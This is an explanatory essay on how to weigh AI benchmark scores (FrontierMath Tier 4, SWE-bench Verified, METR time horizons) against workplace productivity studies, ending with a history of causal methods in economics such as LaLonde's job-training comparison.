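# Benchmark Scores and Field Productivity Studies as Evidence of AI Progress

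## Two kinds of evidence on AI progress, and who relies on which

There are two main kinds of evidence on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, which researchers use to compare AI models. Field evidence consists of measurements of AI's effect on real work, taken from workplace experiments or firms' own records. The two can give very different impressions. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in about fourteen months. Yet in a 2025 trial, experienced software developers took longer to complete their tasks with AI tools than without them.

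Both results can be true because they measure different things. The disagreement is about how much weight each should get in a forecast, with people who build AI systems roughly on one side and economists and general forecasters on the other.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Benchmark scores have climbed most visibly in mathematics. Five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2024 such tests no longer distinguished the leading models from one another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems. The best models at first solved fewer than 2% of them, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6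 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each contributor spent a few weeks on a small research project, then compressed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. At launch, models had solved three of the problems in total, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch wrote on its sample-problem page that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

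Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a top score of 6.3% a few days after launch, with most leading models at zero. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its newest flagship model, lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

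That last figure illustrates saturation, when the best models score so near a benchmark's maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public and Epoch normally leaves them out of its scores, so 97.6% would correspond to 40 correct answers out of 41. Even a much better model than Astra could improve on that by only one problem. Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. According to Sina, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

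The 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found far more errors than expected. The new version corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. A right answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty, so the repairs may account for some of the jump from 38% to 83%, but they cannot explain the whole climb. If an early model had solved three problems and also answered all 19 faulty ones correctly without getting credit, its true score would still have been only 44%.

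OpenAI's role raises a different worry, because the company funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Epoch AI's private Tier 4 set, along with their solutions. If its models had benefited from this access, they should do better on those 28. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% compared with 55% of the rest, though with so few problems the difference is too uncertain to mean much. This result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but does not test Astra.

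Mathematics may also be an unusually favorable subject for AI. Answers are right or wrong, so developers can check them automatically and train models on the results. Much paid work can't be checked this way. Even benchmark results vary by subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra leads the institute's index of math benchmarks but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

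### Time horizons, uplift and transformative AI

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless said otherwise). AI researchers like it partly because its scale has no upper limit, whereas a percentage score stops at 100. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures it on software tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success. The model should therefore complete about four in five software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, but this does not imply that it saves anyone three hours.

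METR (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. Its previous task set gave 165 days, or between four- and fivefold growth a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. Coverage is also patchy because, as METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, limited capacity can make it measure a model late or skip it.

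Field studies, by contrast, usually measure uplift, the gain in speed, quantity or quality that a person gets from working with AI. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples: call center operators became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers with access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished tasks 56% faster. Uplift can also be negative, as it was for the developers in the 2025 trial. Two studies of programmers found effects in opposite directions, which is a reason not to assume that AI has a single effect on work.

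Transformative AI is AI that can change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. An assistant that makes call centers 14% more productive falls far short of this, even if every call center used it. A system that took over most scientific research and engineering, so that new products and processes arrived several times faster, might qualify. People argue about benchmarks and workplace trials largely because they want to know whether transformative AI is coming.

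### Who the outsiders are

Economists and generalist forecasters are the outsiders in this debate, since they judge AI progress without building AI systems. The best-known generalists are superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many kinds of questions. Outsiders tend to give field evidence more weight than AI researchers do.

Baily and his colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, acknowledge that AI has matched human performance on one benchmark after another, but point out that how far those results hold outside the tests is debated. They find the workplace studies encouraging, but argue that neither human-level scores nor successful field tests guarantee that a business can use the technology cost-effectively at scale. They also look at national statistics, where the recent pickup in U.S. labor productivity seemed small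 to them compared with the gains of the late 1990s.

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey for 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most of the 421 participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Five of the eleven questions were about benchmark scores, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one about AI companies' revenue and one about public concern. An economist would probably have asked first whether workers or firms had become more productive, but none of the questions covered this.

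AI developers tend to rely on benchmark scores and economists on field studies, partly for practical reasons. A developer can publish a new model's scores on launch day, next to those of its rivals, and the scores form a trend that anyone can extend. A workplace experiment takes far longer and covers one job in one setting. But it compares working with the tool to working without it, and economists are trained to ask for that comparison.

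These tendencies have many exceptions. METR produces the time horizons that AI researchers like to extrapolate, but also ran the trial in which developers slowed down. Epoch builds benchmarks, yet warns that a high score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research tasks, would not show that AI can automate AI research. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch presents his disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as largely about how much benchmarks reveal.

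Not all outsiders discount the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, although the same superforecasters put artificial general intelligence as late as 2047. The expert group includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the comparison does not cleanly separate builders from outsiders. It seems quite possible to expect very fast progress on a benchmark and still think artificial general intelligence is a long way off. Baily and his colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of technologies that keep productivity growing for a long time.

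### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer once one separates three questions: what a model can do alone on a set task, what a worker gains from using it, and what a firm or a whole economy gains. A Tier 4 score or a time horizon is evidence about the first question, the call center study about the second, and a company's accounts or a country's productivity figures about the third. It is a mistake to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

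A benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps a worker. A benchmark gives the model a well-posed problem and a clear standard of success, while at work someone has to decide what to ask, supply the background, check the output and repair it. Epoch makes this point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A score can also understate a model's usefulness, since a model that gets half its tasks wrong on its own may still help a person who can quickly spot a bad draft.

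The step from the worker to the firm involves some arithmetic. Suppose that a tool helps with a share *s* of the work behind a product and makes that part *k* times faster. If nothing else changes, the new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

If a tool doubles the speed of tasks that take up 30% of working time, total time falls by 15%. Even an infinitely fast tool would cut total time by only 30%, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. A model could therefore go from mediocre to perfect on those tasks and the firm would see only a modest change. The price of the tool also reduces the gain, and the firm still has to turn the time it saves into something it can sell.

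The serious disagreement is over the formula's assumption that the share *s* is fixed. Baily and his colleagues compare two older inventions. The light bulb made nearly every workplace more productive, but once every workplace had one, the extra growth stopped. The electric dynamo led to further improvements because factories, which had run their machines from belts connected to a central source of power, could lay out production differently once they had electric motors. A tool that speeds up a fixed set of tasks is like the light bulb. For AI to be transformative, *s* has to keep growing, either because models take on more kinds of work or because firms reorganize around them. AI researchers who expect this soon can point to rising benchmark scores and lengthening time horizons as signs that models can take on more. Skeptical economists reply that even if models can do more tasks, firms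 may not have handed those tasks over to them.

It therefore makes sense to examine the evidence in the order of the three questions: benchmark scores, then experiments on workers, then firms' records. The forecasts based on all of them come last. At each stage, we can ask what the measurement shows about its own question and what else would have to be true for it to answer the next one.

### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

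By the end of October 2026, the benchmark evidence was abundant and very recent, while the controlled field evidence was older and thinner. Astra had saturated Tier 4, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, depending on the software that connected it to the test. Harder tests still left room for improvement. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each, and Astra solved two. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and later withdrew three. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the company had set the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on at least four in five even if every manuscript settled a separate one. The five field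 studies in Baily and colleagues' table date from 2023 and 2024. Baily and colleagues also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey, mainly of large corporations, in which 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on company-wide earnings. Revenue is a more bullish signal, though it doesn't measure how much customers gain. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and that a year later the total for those two and xAI was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI also found that 25% of new math preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures don't measure how much longer the same papers would have taken without AI.

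## How a benchmark score is produced, and what a saturated benchmark shows

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software for AI models to fix. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and AI companies soon began quoting their scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision in unusual detail, which makes the benchmark a good example of how an ability is turned into a score and what the score leaves out.

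### From an ability to a number

No benchmark can test every way of fixing and extending software, so the original SWE-bench, built in 2023, uses a selection of tasks from 12 Python projects to represent that ability. Each task pairs a GitHub issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, with the pull request, or proposed code change, that resolved it. This selection leaves out private company code and problems that nobody solved. The problem to work on is also chosen in advance, whereas people in a job have to decide for themselves which problems deserve attention.

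OpenAI then had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. That was reasonable, since we learn little about a model when it fails a vague task. But vague requests are common in paid work, and the reviewers were trying to remove them. Naam's critique of AI forecasts, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes this as a selection bias. Researchers need tasks that a machine can mark as done or not done, so their benchmarks lean toward clearly defined work.

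A benchmark also needs an answer that a computer can check. Each SWE-bench problem has two sets of tests, which are small programs that check how the software behaves. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterward, which catches fixes that break something else. In a job, a programmer is trying to give the person who asked for the fix what they wanted, and can go back and ask them. The tests check only the parts of that goal that somebody thought to write as code.

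The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. A harness, the software that connects a model to its task, lets the model read files and run commands within a limit on time or money. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the issues and code changes grew out of collaboration, often with long exchanges between a project's contributors and the maintainers who run it. A new employee could ask those people for the missing context, but no harness supplies it.

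A program then runs the tests, and the model earns the point only if all of them pass. Nobody reads the code, whereas a colleague normally would before it went into a product. All failures count the same. A change that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that would have deleted customers' records, though an employer would consider the second much worse.

Finally, someone reports a percentage, usually the best one available. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 548 entries on a public leaderboard in July 2026, partly because one model can appear several times at different effort settings. A company launching a model has an obvious reason to quote its model's highest score. Luck can also raise the score if the company reports the best of several runs. If a model solves 80% of 500 problems on average, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 1.8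 points, so the best of five runs could be about two points above the average a buyer can expect. On a set of 41 problems, the difference could be about seven points. These differences are small compared with a rise from 50% to 80%, but they can easily reverse the order of two rival models.

### SWE-bench Verified from launch to retirement

In early 2025 the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, according to METR (2026). The top score reached 74.9% by about August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. This slower improvement made OpenAI wonder whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

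OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In a problem from the code checker Pylint, for example, the tests look for a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a model could write a correct fix using another name and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one code change in the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues. The model was given a description of only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

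OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A solver that failed those 82 and got everything else right would score about 84%. A model may score higher by guessing what a faulty test requires, but the 84% figure suggests that a score of 80.9% was already close to the practical maximum.

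Models could also pass faulty tests if they had already seen the answers. The 12 projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number.

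This is strong evidence that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores. The questioning deliberately prompted the models to recall the problems, which an ordinary test run does not do, and OpenAI gives no estimate in percentage points. Its conclusion that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible for the last few points. That doesn't rule out real progress earlier, and OpenAI itself says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, so it's hard to say what ability a score of 80.9% represents.

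OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, a team of software engineers judged 249 broken, with five engineers looking at each task. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

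Models could score 80.3% on a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks were faulty, partly because some of the faults made tasks easier. In those tasks, the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of a benchmark on which its own models compete, but it has published examples, and anyone can look at the public problems. Epoch AI's repairs to FrontierMath also suggest that such errors are common even in carefully made benchmarks.

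### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

METR studied a different weakness, which is that code can pass all the tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 SWE-bench projects to review code changes as they normally would, either accepting each one or requesting revisions. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the 500 problems. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

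People disagree about code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

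Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, faults the tests could not detect. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

The comparison put the models at an important disadvantage by giving each a single attempt. A human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints. But the comparison also favored the models, because the maintainers did not count the lack of proper tests against the AI-written changes, though a project would usually require tests. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. I would not apply the 24-point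 figure to the models of late 2026, but the basic finding that tests miss things maintainers care about does not depend on that figure.

For forecasting, whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing matters more than its size, because the trend in benchmark scores would be roughly right if the gap were constant but would exaggerate progress if it were widening. METR found that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

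### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

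A benchmark can mislead even when its questions come from a respected source. The AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, bans calculators, so its problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it does arithmetic with larger numbers, which is difficult for language models.

In the review, pairs of reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately, and an article can omit evidence of validity for a perfectly good benchmark. The review also ends before the benchmarks that dominated 2025 and 2026, some of which take their tasks from paid work. Despite these limits, a benchmark's name is a weak guide to what it measures.

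Zhu analyzed 96 entries on the leaderboard that had scores on all twelve of its main benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitate paid or multi-step work, and the rest cover subjects such as science and instruction following. Scores on the benchmarks tended to rise and fall together, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. The four work-like benchmarks did not form a separate group.

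The scores may rise together because models have something like a general ability that any decent benchmark measures, or because developers train each new model for all of these tests at once. Zhu's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include only benchmark scores, not economic results. Either way, rising scores on twelve benchmarks provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

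### What saturation shows

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 of them had high or very high saturation. Their measure compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in the scores. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are those two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, then

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

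saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five best models tie, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

This sense of saturation is looser than the one used for FrontierMath Tier 4, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is. Suppose the top five models score between 75% and 81% on a benchmark of 500 problems. The index would be 0.79, so the benchmark would count as highly saturated even though the best model still misses almost a fifth of the problems.

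The verdict also depends on how the noise is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of problems, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not distort the comparison. With the full 500 instead, the index in my example would be about 0.005, which they would class as very low. When they checked the effect of this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same category, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. I have more confidence in their finding that benchmarks with fewer problems tend to saturate more. Older ones do too, although the simple trend with age is not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

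When scores are close to 100%, as on Tier 4, saturation shows that the best models can solve the tasks as set, with that harness and budget. Akhtar and colleagues regard this as a sign of genuine mastery if the benchmark is valid. SWE-bench Verified shows that scores can also level off because the remaining unsolved questions are unfair.

A saturated benchmark does not show how well models would do on harder problems of the same type, or on parts of a job that the benchmark left out. It also does not show how well they would do on the same problems in different words, and language models are known to be sensitive to wording.

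### Why the scores still count

Speed is the most obvious advantage of benchmarks. By the time METR published its maintainers' verdicts, newer models were already available. Reusing the same tasks also exposes mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its 500 problems stay the same and anyone can reread them, whereas nobody can go back and re-examine a workplace as it was on a particular day in 2024.

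Some benchmark errors lower models' scores. Many of the bad tests that OpenAI found marked correct work as wrong, so errors in a benchmark don't necessarily mean that its scores overstate models' ability.

Success on problems that the model can't have seen is the hardest result to explain away. The FrontierMath problems were unpublished, and the two Erdős problems that Astra solved had no known solution to memorize. Results like these establish that a model can do a certain kind of work at least sometimes, but not how often it would do so in a job or at what cost. METR takes a similar view of its own study and advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not as decisive.

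### The time horizon and its ceiling

A percentage on a benchmark has no obvious meaning outside that benchmark. METR ran into this problem in 2025, when models were improving very quickly on tests but still could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure that was easier to interpret. METR had noticed that AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, so the length of a task might predict whether a model would succeed.

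To find out, METR timed people with the right expertise on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Human time did predict success well. METR summarizes the relationship for each model with a curve, which can be written as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

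The result is in hours, which are easy to understand, and this helped make the chart of time horizons famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople repeatedly reposting it, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The time horizon alone doesn't support that, since a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in a morning.

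Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. A model could therefore make the tenfold increase from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. This makes a trend line that covers both ranges harder to interpret.

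The human completion times are another source of error. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded, and an estimate for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is expected, since an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR.

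The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the longest tasks in the set limit it in practice. Once a model completes most of them, METR has few failures to use in locating the 50% point and has to extend the curve beyond its data. Adding longer tasks is hard, because somebody has to spend days on each attempt or METR has to guess how long the work would take. By November 2026, METR had mentioned the difficulty in the title of an update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

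Data from inside OpenAI suggest that success rates on tasks of similar length can also vary with the setting. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos preview implied 80% success on software tasks of about three hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the methods of estimating time differ. But the kind of work seems to matter as much as its length, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. Naam concludes from the data on real work that METR's chart is badly misleading. That seems too strong to me, because OpenAI's 46% was double the figure for March.

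In its November update, METR tried to address some of this by including much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. METR's researchers had to score those designs themselves, so this kind of test loses much of the speed and repeatability that make benchmarks attractive.

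## Why economists want causal evidence

A researcher can rank AI models on a benchmark without estimating what people would have achieved without them. Economists want that estimate, partly because their own field spent years making such estimates badly. Until the 1980s, they mostly judged policies from records of past outcomes, using statistical adjustments to make unlike groups comparable. Two papers published three years apart made the results hard to trust.

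### From Leamer's complaint to the Nobel prizes

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, compared the typical economist to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. Another farmer looks at the same data and credits the shade. Leamer thought his fellow economists made matters worse by fitting perhaps thousands of statistical models and reporting the ones they liked. He wrote that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously."

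Leamer used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 to show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of model. A simple model estimated that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of seven. He then varied which factors the model had to include. A researcher who trusted only the measures of punishment could get any estimate from about one to 23 murders prevented per execution. One who trusted only the economic measures could get any estimate from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused.

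Leamer wanted economists to publish the whole range. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, checked the standard methods more directly by running them on a case where an experiment had already measured the effect. In the 1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job-training program, guaranteed people with poor prospects a job for nine to 18 months. The program chose among qualified applicants at random, so it was a randomized controlled trial. The men were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. In 1978 the men who had been through the program earned on average $886 more, in 1982 dollars, than those who had not been selected.

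LaLonde then set the control group aside and worked as an economist without an experiment would have. He used several common methods to compare the same trainees with 2,493 male heads of household from a national survey.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on men's yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| Applicants left out by chance | +$886 |
| Survey men, no adjustment | −$15,578 |
| Survey men, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 |
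| Growth in earnings since 1975, against survey men | +$425 |
| The same, adjusted for age | −$749 |
| Survey men, adjusted for all recorded characteristics and past earnings | −$1,228 |

Nobody would believe that job training reduced these men's earnings by $15,578 a year. In 1975, before the program, the survey men earned $19,056 and the trainees $3,066. The comparison of earnings growth came much closer to the experimental result, but LaLonde argued that an economist without the experiment would have had good reasons to reject it. The women's results were more worrying. One survey group closely resembled the female trainees in background and earlier earnings, and the comparison passed the usual statistical checks. The experiment put the women's gain at $851, and the comparison still overstated it by about $2,100.

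The experimental estimates are also imprecise. The $886 estimate has a standard error of $476, so the true effect on the men could have been close to zero or as high as $1,800. That range is wide, but it is much smaller than an error of $9,000 or $16,000.

In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke (2010) say they think Leamer's remedy helped a little, but that the larger improvement came when economists began to choose research designs that could isolate cause and effect. Some ran experiments. In Mexico, for example, the Progresa program offered randomly selected mothers cash if they sent their children to school and had the children's nutrition monitored. Others looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event sorts people into groups for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. In 1980 a boatlift from Cuba enlarged Miami's labor force by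 about 7% in three months, and the economist David Card used it to study how immigration affects local workers.

Angrist and Pischke's best example of the older mistakes comes from schools. Many studies found that children in smaller classes did worse on tests. This was probably at least partly because schools often put struggling children in small classes.

Joshua Angrist is one of the leaders of the movement he describes, but the Nobel committees came to a similar view. The 2019 economics prize went to Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer for their experimental approach to reducing global poverty. In 2021 Card received half the prize, and Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the other half. In *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited the three with clarifying which conclusions about cause and effect such studies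 allow. Several economists in the movement had close academic ties. Card and Angrist both wrote their doctoral theses at Princeton under Orley Ashenfelter, according to Social Science Space's *2021 Nobels in Economics a Victory in the Credibility Revolution* (2021), and Ashenfelter and Card advised LaLonde.

### Treatment effects and the selection term

Economists now usually define an effect through potential outcomes. Suppose *Y* is the number of tasks a worker completes in a day. Each worker has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with an AI tool and *Y*(0) without it. The worker's treatment effect is the difference between them, and the average treatment effect is

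E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the workers. The difficulty is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same worker on the same day. The missing one is the counterfactual, and every method for measuring the effect of AI on work is a way of filling it in.

The easiest way is to compare people who use the tool with people who don't. The difference between their average outputs splits into two parts:

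E[*Y* | user] − E[*Y* | non-user] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | user] + (E[*Y*(0) | user] − E[*Y*(0) | non-user])

The selection term, in parentheses at the end, is the gap there would have been between the two groups without the tool.

A hypothetical firm of 100 workers shows how large that term can be. Keen and able workers adopt the tool first, and the tool raises everyone's output by exactly one task a day.

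| Illustrative numbers | Workers | Of whom use the tool | Tasks a day without it | Tasks a day with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen and able | 50 | 40 | 12 | 13 |
| Others | 50 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The 50 users average 12.2 tasks a day and the 50 non-users 8.8, so users appear to be 39% more productive. Without the tool, however, the users would have averaged 11.2. The tool therefore adds one task a day, or 9%, and the other 2.4 tasks of the gap come from selection. Even if the tool had lowered each user's output by one task a day, the users would have averaged 10.2 and still appeared 16% more productive than the non-users.

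An analyst who knew which workers were keen could compare equally keen workers and recover the right answer. This requires what Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call unconfoundedness, which means that who gets the treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. A company's records contain job titles and years of service, but probably not how keen each worker is. Surveys that ask users how much faster they have become avoid the comparison with colleagues, but users must then guess their own *Y*(0), which the developers in the 2025 trial got wrong.

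Imbens, a 2021 laureate, and Yiqing Xu revisited LaLonde's problem using better methods developed over the four decades since. For a subset of the men with longer earnings histories, the experiment showed an effect of $1,794. Several modern methods produced estimates close to that when the comparison group came from one national survey. When it came from another survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

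They then ran a placebo test on the methods by estimating the program's effect on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect had to be zero, but the estimates showed large losses. The methods that had come close to $1,794 may therefore have done so by luck. Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods can sometimes match an experiment.

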